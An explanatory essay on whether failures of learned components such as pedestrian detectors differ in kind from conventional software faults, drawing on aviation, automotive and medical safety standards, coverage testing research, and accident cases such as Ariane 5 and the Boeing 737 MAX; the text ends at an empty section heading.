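# Do Failures of Learned Models Differ in Kind from Conventional Software Failures?

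## How safety-critical software is approved, and what a learned component is

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the software that controls an airliner's flight surfaces, a car's brakes or the beam in a radiotherapy machine. A company that builds such a product has to justify confidence that the software is safe enough to use. Engineers use the term "assurance" for the activities and evidence that justify this confidence. Companies usually provide it by following a published standard, such as DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars or IEC 62304 for medical devices. All three standards were developed for code that people design and write line by line.

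Some of the same products now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual example is a camera system that detects pedestrians. The question is whether these components' failures differ in kind from those of ordinary software or are only more frequent. Safety standards require specific kinds of evidence. If learned components can fail in ways that this evidence doesn't cover, a manufacturer could meet every requirement and still have shown little about safety. If the failures are of the familiar kind, regulators can keep most of their current requirements and extend them.

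How well approval works for conventional software is itself unsettled. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, grant that aviation software has a good safety record, but add that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean. The good record does not prove that the standards produced it.

### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a system, such as a wrong line of code. A failure is an occasion on which the system does not do what it should. For example, a programmer might write a line of code for a car-park ticket machine that gives February 28 days in every year. That line is a fault, but it does no harm for years at a time. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault in this state dormant. The failure occurs on 29 February, when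 the machine works out the wrong date and rejects a valid ticket.

It is also a systematic failure, which means that a design fault causes it and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Every machine running the program will reject tickets on that day, and again four years later. If the lamp behind the display burns out, that is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a given lamp will burn out, but an operator with a thousand machines can count the failed lamps and estimate a rate.

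Much of the practice of software assurance follows from this distinction. A second lamp helps when the first wears out, but a second copy of the program does nothing against the February fault, because both copies go wrong together. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a comparison written for the US road-safety regulator, quotes DO-178C to the effect that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified like that of a random hardware failure. Because there is no rate to measure, the software standards grade the care that goes into development.

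Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against what the system is for, which the written specification only describes. This distinction matters a good deal for learned components. Software can follow its specification exactly and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences. Faulty specifications are common in ordinary software too. Van Eikema Hommes, drawing on earlier safety research, attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements and only a minority to code that departs from them.

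### What a learned component is

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) distinguishes a programmed component, which someone implements in a programming language (by hand or with a code generator), from a machine-learning component, which is a trained model. Models are most commonly trained by supervised learning. To build a pedestrian detector this way, people typically collect a large set of road images and label each one with the right answer. The developers choose a model, often a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training program runs the model on an image, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this a very large number of times. The developers then measure how often the model errs on labelled images they kept out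 of training.

If the result is good enough, the developers freeze the model, meaning they fix its parameters so that it stops learning, and install it in the product. The car then runs ordinary software that does arithmetic with a large file of numbers. Some systems keep learning in use, but frozen models are simpler, and existing standards come closer to fitting them.

Three facts about this procedure recur in the dispute. The training images cover only some of what the camera will capture. The measured error rate is a statistical estimate, and Salay and colleagues warn that the rate in operation may differ from it. They also note that training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

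The failures of a frozen model have features of both kinds. Given the same input under the same conditions, the model will normally repeat a mistake, so its failures are systematic by the definition above. Yet its developers describe them with an error rate, as engineers do for random failures in hardware such as lamps. The relevance of that rate to safety depends on how closely the test images resemble what the model will encounter on the road.

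### How the three standards work

The three standards follow the same basic process. Engineers work out what harm the system could do and grade the software accordingly. They write requirements, design and code to meet them, and keep a record, called traceability, that links each requirement to its design, code and tests in both directions. Reviewers check each stage, testers run the software against the requirements, and anyone changing an approved version must follow a controlled procedure. The grade, or assurance level, determines how much of this work the developers must do and how strictly.

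*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces DO-178C, the aviation software standard, from a first document in 1982 through a complete rewrite in 1992 (DO-178B) to the current edition, an update that the drafting committee finished in 2011. Its levels run from A, for software whose malfunction could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software that has no safety effect and no objectives to meet. DO-178B set 66 objectives at Level A, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which gives the cabin entertainment system as its example of software with no effect on the aircraft's operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance but allows others, according to its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). An applicant who uses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the software's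 level and produce the evidence.

Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, to find out what a perfect set of such evidence would establish. They found that the argument relies on a separate safety process and on system requirements that come from outside the standard. The objectives give grounds for thinking that the software does what its requirements call for, but others must judge whether those requirements describe safe behaviour. This division of labour works tolerably well for a flight-control law, because engineers can write the law down. It is less obvious what the detailed requirement for "recognise a pedestrian" would be.

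ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A up to D, with a QM (quality management) category for items that need no special safety measures. DO-178C levels depend only on how bad the outcome could be, but an ASIL also depends on the driver's exposure to the situation and on controllability, the chance that the people involved can avoid the harm.

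Scoring exposure and controllability as well as severity can take a potentially fatal hazard out of the safety grades altogether. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of a car that leaves a motorway by a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar loses the car in front, and the system may not slow down in time. Severity gets the top score, S3. Exposure gets a low score because drivers are seldom in this position, and controllability gets the most favourable scores because the driver can brake. The combined result is QM, which is outside the safety grades. The final grade must reflect the worst operating situation, so another scenario might raise it, but she finds it unclear what evidence supports the assumption that the driver will cope. Where good data on exposure and controllability are missing, she regards using severity alone as the conservative choice.

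The car standard also recommends specific methods, whereas DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the choice of method largely to the developer. Part 6, on software, lists methods in tables and rates each one for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Salay and colleagues count 75 of these methods, 34 of them for individual software units. For handling errors in the software architecture, for example, graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced service) is highly recommended at ASILs C and D, and independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended at ASIL D.

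IEC 62304, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has three safety classes for medical device software. Its 2015 amendment, *Medical device software* (IEC, 2015), puts software in class C if it can contribute to a situation with an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, in class B if the possible injury is not serious, and in class A otherwise. The manufacturer assigns the class after taking into account safeguards outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off or a hospital procedure, and may add a safeguard to lower the class. Proposals to put a simple, conventional monitor around a learned component use the same idea.

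The medical standard does not require development steps to follow a set order. It gives maintenance the same weight as development because, IEC explains, many incidents in the field follow from servicing and inappropriate software updates. It leaves the validation and final release of the whole device to other standards.

*First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* (Höss, Lampe and colleagues, 2014) describes how a hospital team in Heidelberg applied the European version of the standard to a small program for an ion-beam radiotherapy centre. After technicians adjust the beam, the program compares the old and new settings of 177 control units and lists the checks that staff must run before treating patients again. The worst possible failure was reporting that no checks were needed when a beam setting was out of tolerance. The team gave each requirement its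 own identifier, spent about 87 hours on risk assessment, wrote 63 test cases and put 38 risk control measures in place, which took 240 person-days. This work went into a program whose job a person can state in one sentence and whose correct output a person can work out for any pair of settings files.

Change control follows the same logic in all three fields. Under the FAA circular, a developer who modifies approved software carries out a change impact analysis to identify what changed, what the change affects, and which checks to repeat. This procedure saves work only if the developer can argue that most of the program is unaffected.

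### A worked example of coverage

DO-178C differs most visibly from its counterparts in its objectives for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. Testers write tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code those tests reached. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for the standard's 1992 edition, explain that this check is needed because tests written from requirements cannot reveal code that does something no requirement mentions. A gap in coverage may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

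The objectives are stricter at higher levels. At Levels A to C, the tests must execute every statement. At Levels A and B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose an aircraft's software deploys the ground spoilers, panels that reduce lift after landing, when the aircraft is on the ground (A) and the pilot has either armed the spoilers (B) or selected reverse thrust (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but testing four of them is enough for MC/DC.

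| Test | A: on ground | B: armed | C: reverse thrust | Spoilers deploy? | What the test proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes | Arming is enough on the ground; the starting point for tests 2 and 3 |
| 2 | false | true | false | no | Only A differs from test 1, so A by itself changes the outcome |
| 3 | true | false | false | no | Only B differs from test 1, so B by itself changes the outcome |
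| 4 | true | false | true | yes | Only C differs from test 3, so C by itself changes the outcome |

If the programmer had forgotten the on-ground condition, test 2 would expose the mistake by deploying the spoilers in flight. If the code ignored reverse thrust, test 4 would catch it. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy the weaker Level B objective, because the decision is true in one and false in the other, but they would miss both mistakes.

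MC/DC can also miss errors. If the programmer had written an exclusive "or", so that the spoilers stay shut when the pilot has both armed them and selected reverse thrust, all four tests would still pass. The advantage of MC/DC is that it requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs. A decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report decisions with more than 36 conditions in real Level A systems. With 36 inputs there are about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to run at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC might need 37 tests. The method suits code whose behaviour depends on its decisions, but it can measure little in a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters.

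### What a recall record can show

Assurance happens before release, and recalls are among the few public sources on what happens afterwards. A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product already sold, so a software update can be a recall. In the United States, medical device makers report recalls to the Food and Drug Administration, and carmakers report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Wallace and Kuhn (2001) analysed 15 years of medical device recall data in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*.

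A recall record typically identifies the product and the maker, gives a date and the number of units, and describes the problem and the remedy, often in a few sentences. Device records also carry a class for the seriousness of the hazard. The code, the test results and any training data stay with the manufacturer. A record may mention "software" without indicating whether the part at fault was learned or programmed. Records usually omit the number of hours or patients for which the product worked properly, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from a count of recalls alone. They also omit faults that nobody noticed. This matters for learned components because their mistakes, such as a missed lesion, can look like ordinary bad luck and may never reach anyone who would report them as a defect.

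### Three senses of "differ in kind"

People who disagree about learned components often mean different things by "a difference in kind." One meaning is that the failures have different causes. Salay and colleagues accept that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as a defect in the training set, but hold that the resulting failure is a wrong output for some input, which is how most software fails.

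A separate question is whether reviews and tests find the faults of learned components before release about as well as they find coding mistakes, or systematically miss them. Failures can also go undetected in use. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that the system signals to its user from those it does not. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian gives no warning, but neither does a ticket machine with the wrong calendar, so the lack of a warning does not by itself make a failure new. It is harder to test the claim that learned components fail without warning in places where no reviewer would have thought to look.

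The last sense is repair. The programmer of the ticket machine can find the line about February, correct it, and argue that the rest of the program is unchanged. The developers of a pedestrian detector usually retrain it, which can alter every parameter. Retraining may well fix the failure, but they then have to show that the new model still handles the cases the old one got right.

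## The case that learned components fail in a new way

Aviation standards writers have made this case themselves. In 2019, EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, formed a working group on artificial intelligence. It works jointly with a committee of the American body SAE International, and by early 2021 the two had more than 500 members from aircraft makers, suppliers, research institutes and regulators. That spring they published a statement of concerns as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). The group compared existing standards with the way developers typically build learned components, and EUROCAE describes the result as a gap analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used".

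A gap analysis compares standards with working practices. It does not study accidents, and aviation had little accident evidence on learned components. As late as November 2024, *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The case therefore starts from the standards' assumptions about software. Its supporters argue that learned components break several of these assumptions at once, so failures can get past every check.

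### A task without a complete specification

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and then check each stage of development against the one before. This assumption holds for the ticket machine, because the calendar rule can be stated in one sentence and covers every date. Salay and colleagues, following an earlier analysis of driver-assistance systems, doubt that any such rule exists for recognising a pedestrian. They write that functions that depend on perceiving human categories may be "inherently unspecifiable".

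*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows how hard it is to write a rule for recognizing pedestrians. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But that description leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and anyone whose head is behind a sign. A rule can also work by exclusion. An object 8 feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but this rules out very little. Most of what a car's camera records fits neither rule. Writing the rules in formal logic doesn't help much, because "leg" and "torso" then need definitions in terms of pixels, and those are as hard to write as the definition of "pedestrian".

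Developers use examples instead of a specification. A specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a training set is a finite list. Salay and Czarnecki add that even a representative list may contain few dangerous cases, since these tend to be rare. Training fits the model to the examples, so good agreement with them is expected and doesn't independently check the model.

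In their conference keynote *EUROCAE WG114*, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), three leaders of the aviation group, raised the related question of how data sets might contribute to the specification. A problem arises if the data set is itself the specification, because nobody can call the data set wrong when there is nothing to compare it with.

Only one level of a learned component's specification is missing. Salay and colleagues point out that the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", is easy to state and to trace to the hazard of hitting one. Developers can also write careful requirements for the data (so many images at night, so many in rain) and check the collection against them. But they cannot write the level in between, where an ordinary specification would give the correct output for each input.

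### Tracing and reading the weights

Without that middle level, engineers cannot trace the parts of a learned model to requirements. In conventional software, a reviewer can pick a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. If it serves none, it should probably be removed. The same question about a single weight in a network has no useful answer. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) gives two reasons. First, a model often has millions of parameters, and different subsets of them become active for different inputs, so nobody can follow one parameter's effect on the output. Second, no engineer derived the parameters from physics or from a requirement.

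A reviewer would struggle to read a neural network's design and judge whether it makes sense, because its parts aren't labeled with what they represent. Some other learned models are easier to read. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, for example, the parts can stand for things like temperature and type of precipitation. Models that can represent more complicated patterns are usually harder to read. Salay and Czarnecki think being able to read the design matters most when there is a specification to compare it with. They think it would still help with pedestrian detection, because people know what pedestrians look like and could spot bad logic without a specification.

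Researchers have built tools that explain a network's individual decisions, but Salay and Czarnecki accept an explanation as safety evidence only if it describes what the network actually computed. A tool can instead learn to produce the kind of reason a person would give for the decision, regardless of the computation.

### Errors the developers expect

Everyone involved knows that conventional software has bugs, but the standards still treat each known error as something to remove. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as requiring developers, at every ASIL, to treat each failed test as serious and assess it carefully. A small failure rate is acceptable in hardware, but not in software when the developers have already tried the inputs that cause the failures.

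Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the right answer on 9,990 of 10,000 test images. If a conventional program failed ten tests, a programmer would look for the faulty lines of code. The detector's developers can add the ten failed images to the training set and train again, but then they need fresh test images, and the new model will very likely get some of those wrong. At some point they stop and accept an error rate. Every step may have gone as planned, and there may be no single mistake that caused the failures.

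This is probably the best argument for a difference in kind, since some failures are expected even when the developers do everything right. Salay and colleagues still classify the result as an ordinary wrong output. Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who co-wrote the study of medical device recalls, goes a little further in his lecture slides, *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (2024). He suggests that replacing people with learned components changes the nature of system failures. He asks whether these failures will come to look more like those involving human factors, but leaves the question open.

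### Why structural coverage loses its meaning

Testing is where most of the money goes. Kuhn puts it at 88% of development cost for life-critical aviation software, with 12% for writing the code. Structural coverage is the main measure of whether that testing reached everything. The program that runs a simple network repeats something like this for each layer:

```
for each neuron j:
    total = bias[j]
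    for each input i:
        total = total + weight[j, i] * input[i]
    if total > 0:  output[j] = total
    else:          output[j] = 0
```

A single photograph executes every line. Across thousands of neurons, some totals will be above zero and some below, so the "if" is both true and false in one run. The loops continue and then end. Each decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC, the strictest of the aviation measures, requires nothing more. The tester has reached full coverage with a picture that might not even contain a pedestrian, and would also reach it if the network had random weights and detected nothing.

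In the ground-spoiler example, a test revealed the forgotten condition by producing the wrong result, and unreached code would have shown up as a gap in coverage. A network that has never learned about wheelchairs has no unreached line of code to reveal the omission. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, makes the same point about single test cases when it restates the group's concerns. Kuhn asks, "What if the code is always the same, and only the inputs matter?" In *Assured Autonomy*, his slides for the US nuclear regulator, he says that structural coverage cannot be used for neural networks.

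A tester could count each neuron as a separate decision instead of counting lines. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), full MC/DC then becomes either trivial or intractable, depending on the function each neuron applies to its total. It is trivial with tanh, a smooth curve with no branch to cover. ReLU is the "if" in the code above, so each neuron is either on or off, and adding a neuron can double the number of on–off patterns.

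The problem does not affect every learned component. Salay and Czarnecki note that branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to decision trees, which are also learned but consist of explicit yes-or-no questions. Coverage also keeps its usual meaning for the ordinary code around a network, such as the code that reads the camera.

### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for line coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold. They compared the two measures on ten inputs and judged neuron coverage a much better guide to how thorough the tests were. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so there was still room for tests to score higher.

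Other experiments found high neuron coverage much easier to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites some in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and adds that networks can still go wrong on unusual inputs after the tests have covered every neuron. Coverage varies a great deal with the network and the inputs, and a lower threshold makes any neuron easier to count as covered, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

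Researchers responded with finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions, and look for tests in which each condition independently changes the decision.

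A coverage measure is useful if test sets that score higher also expose more failures. The results on this were poor. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs in a test set, meaning images altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Five structural measures showed no meaningful positive correlation. In a smaller experiment with one version of the adapted MC/DC, the correlation across 200 test sets of 1,000 images was −0.54, so test sets with more failures tended to have lower coverage. That figure comes from one network and one kind of attack, and images built to fool a network are not the same as failures on the road. But a paper by another group, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also found only a limited correlation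 between coverage and how well networks withstand altered inputs.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) still treats these measures as candidates for certification, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) starts from the same analogy between neurons and lines of code. One weakness of the analogy, identified in *Quantitative Projection Coverage*, is that engineers cannot give an individual neuron a meaning in advance. When tests miss a condition that a requirement mentions, such as "on the ground", engineers know what to test next, but they learn very little from a neuron that never became active.

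Kuhn prefers to measure the inputs. Engineers describe each input by a set of features and check which combinations of feature values the data contain. His example uses 21,151 satellite images of Southern California and 10,849 of Northern California, with models trained to detect whether an image contains an aeroplane. The model trained on the larger, southern set did worse on the northern images, while the model trained on the northern set showed no drop on the southern images.

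That result is surprising, since more data usually helps. Kuhn and colleagues described the images by 12 features with three values each, which gives 594 possible pairs of values. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs found in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2% of those found in the southern set. This difference is consistent with the result, but Kuhn regards the link with accuracy as unproven, and one pair of data sets cannot establish it. Someone also has to decide in advance which features of an image matter.

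### How ISO 26262's methods fared

Salay and his colleagues also went through the software part of ISO 26262 and checked whether each recommended method could apply to a learned component. The 2018 report lists 83 methods and the 2017 paper lists 75, a difference that matches the eight coding guidelines in the longer list. Both include 34 methods for individual software units. In the later report, Salay and Czarnecki judged these as follows.

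| Unit-level methods | Examples | Judgement for learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Design notations (4) | Natural language, formal notation | Apply, though standard forms may not exist yet |
| Design principles (10) | No recursion, limited use of pointers | Do not apply |
| Verification (8) | Walk-through, static analysis | Mostly applicable in principle; walk-through and inspection need a readable model |
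| Unit tests (5) | Interface test, fault injection | Four apply fully, partly or with changes; comparing a design model with its code does not |
| Deriving test cases (4) | Boundary values, error guessing | Apply as far as a partial specification exists |
| Structural coverage (3) | Branch coverage, MC/DC | Do not apply directly; other measures might serve the same purpose |

In the 2017 paper, about 40% of the 34 methods did not apply at all. A significant part carried over unchanged, and most of those methods treat the component as a closed box. Fault injection does not, but it also carried over, because a tester can randomly change some of a network's weights. The rest needed adapting. For example, reviewers cannot do an ordinary walk-through of a neural network because they cannot read it. The highly recommended methods that carried over were mostly for the lower ASILs, so the standard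 offered the least help with the highest-risk components.

Salay and Czarnecki then calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would survive if a component lacked either a specification or a readable design. For each ASIL *a*, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods *m* of a given type. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the four ASILs, a readable component without a specification keeps 0.50 of verification and 0.52 of testing. An unreadable component with a specification keeps 0.26 of verification but 0.97 of testing.

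A network that detects pedestrians has both problems, a combination the two researchers did not score. A method can work for such a network only if it works for each problem separately, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. The scores are the researchers' judgements about which methods work, and other engineers might judge some methods differently.

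They proposed keeping the standard but changing its requirements. Developers would first have to show that they could not program the function. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" should be ordinary code, using radar or laser sensors, while "detect pedestrians" may need learning. Developers would also specify the data, write down whatever partial rules they could, such as the height limit, and use those rules to check the model's output. The standard's requirements would be rewritten in terms of their purpose, so that a rule about variable names becomes a rule about clarity.

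The discussion above covers the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and research from 2017 and 2018. ISO has since published a second edition and a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. In aviation, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency have endorsed the statement of concerns, and the working group went on to draft a dedicated standard, ED-324. The regulators have treated the gaps as problems to solve and have not concluded that learned components can never be approved.

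### Look-up tables and numerical code

Much of this is also true of conventional software. An engine controller may take its ignition timing from a table of hundreds of entries that engineers filled in from measurements. The code that reads the table is a few lines long, and one test can execute all of it without checking most of the entries. A program that multiplies matrices to estimate an aircraft's position will also reach full coverage after a run or two. Salay and colleagues concede that ISO 26262 favours one style of programming and makes it hard to approve mature alternatives such as functional programming. Some of their 40% therefore reflects how the standard was written, not anything specific to learned components.

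The usual reply is that a network's parameters come from a different source than those in conventional software. *Formal and Practical Elements* contrasts them with the parameters of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position or speed from noisy sensors, and of a yaw controller, which steadies an aircraft's heading. Engineers derive the parameters of both from physics or requirements. Each entry in the ignition table came from data, but it still represents the right timing at a certain engine speed and load. An engineer can measure the correct value on a test bench and change that entry, knowing that the change affects only nearby conditions. Coverage is little help in checking either the table or a network's weights, but the engineer has other ways to check the table and lacks them for the weights.

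The reply works for pedestrian detection, but it doesn't cover everything that developers train. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that advises pilots on cruising altitude and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Its weights are as hard to read as any other network's, but engineers can compare its answers with the algorithm's. The FAA and the company agreed on a way to show compliance at a low assurance level. Conversely, a pedestrian detector written entirely by hand would still have no complete specification, because that problem comes from the task. The case for a new kind of failure is strongest where a component has both an incomplete specification and the unreadable weights that training produces.

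## The case that these are ordinary design faults

The opposing view is that a network's failures are systematic, like the ticket machine's. Once developers have frozen a network, the product runs a fixed program with a fixed file of numbers. If it misses a pedestrian, engineers can feed the recorded image back into the same software and it will miss the pedestrian again. Some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a result, but engineers can usually fix the order, though this slows the software. Adding a second copy of the network does not help, because both copies make the same mistake on the same image.

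The argument applies only to models that have stopped learning. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) likewise excludes networks that continue training in flight.

The failures of a frozen model are systematic in that engineers can easily reproduce them, but they are harder to predict than the ticket machine's. That machine fails on 29 February, and anyone can look up the next one. A network may fail on one arrangement of pixels that no camera will ever record again. Engineers can sometimes describe a wider condition in which it fails, such as pedestrians in dark clothes at night, but they have to discover that condition by testing.

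### Behaviour stored in data

The aviation and car standards both cover program behaviour that depends on data outside the code. DO-178C has rules for parameter data items, which are files, such as configuration tables and databases, that change what software does without changing the executable program. The software part of ISO 26262 has an annex on calibration data, meaning values, such as an engine's idle speed, that engineers set after building the program. The ignition table in the previous section is calibration data. On this view, a network's weights are a very large parameter file.

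Conventional parameter files have also caused serious failures. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop classified 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace, and traced 16% to configurable data. In 1999, a missing decimal point in a data file made a Titan IV B rocket's upper stage lose control and leave a satellite in the wrong orbit. In 2015, an Airbus A400M crashed on a test flight, killing four people, because software parameters were lost during installation.

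Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating weights as a parameter data item but decided against it, because DO-178C would then require the developer to verify "all behavior" of the program that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a short list of simple settings, but they judged it impossible for a large network. An engineer can spot a missing decimal point in a rocket's filter constant by knowing roughly what the value should be, but nobody has that knowledge for an individual weight among millions.

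### Wrong requirements in conventional software

Conventional software has often lacked a complete specification, and some of its worst failures began with that gap. This history is a reply to those who see the lack of a complete specification as a main reason to think that learned components fail in a new way.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that testers found late in the development of two NASA spacecraft. She counted 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's that were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made that human error likely.

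About half of the faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were behavioural, meaning the function existed but did not follow the requirements. In other cases the programmers had left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or had used a wrong value in a condition or limit. All three types occurred mainly because people had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause, a requirement was missing. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

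About half of the faults were departures from the requirements, so these figures only partly fit the claim that the code did what was specified. They do show that good programming would not have been enough. The figures cover only two projects and errors that testers caught before the software could do harm, so they describe what late testing finds, not what causes accidents. In 1991, long before anyone proposed putting a deep network in a car, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson published a list of assumptions that often prove false in control systems. Lutz cites this list, which includes the assumption that engineers can specify the software's correct behaviour in all possible circumstances.

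Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for spacecraft and other complicated systems into deployment and beyond. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they studied seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed after something went wrong in flight.

Prokop's 55 incidents are more relevant to the question because they happened in use. She judged that extra code could have averted 40% of them, including cases of missing requirements, and that only 18% were programming errors in the traditional sense. She writes that one could argue the software "performed exactly as programmed" in all 55. The percentages depend on her team's judgement in hindsight and on which incidents were well documented, so they are not rates for software in general.

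### Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One function in that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The designers of earlier Ariane rockets had wanted this so they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, and launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature.

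Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A value that depended on this speed grew too large for the program to convert from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, running identical software, had shut down for the same reason one data cycle earlier. The main unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and broke up.

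The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed that physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible for those three. The supplier followed its specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it.

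People may disagree about whether the Ariane 5 failure was a requirements failure. Prokop's table lists it as a traditional programming error with no missing code, because the conversion lacked protection. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats it as a case study in system engineering. Both descriptions fit the facts, which is a reason not to rely heavily on anyone's percentages.

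The Inquiry Board criticised a culture that prepared only for random hardware failures, for which an identical backup is a sensible remedy. It recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it to be correct. NASA similarly requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one software error. Engineers who distrust neural networks are asking for much the same precautions, and proponents of the ordinary-fault view can fairly reply that conventional software already needed them.

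### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle at a time. In the first crash, off Indonesia, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

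The software responded as designed to a false reading. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in 2019 that the design relied on assumptions about how pilots would react, which followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Given those assumptions, relying on a single sensor had met the certification requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that the same fault would set off.

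Prokop classes the two crashes as missing code. She also lists them among the 16% of incidents that were "unknown-unknowns", which a project could not reasonably have foreseen. The second classification is hard to accept, because any reviewer could have seen from the documents that the design depended on one sensor.

### Attempts at approval under existing rules

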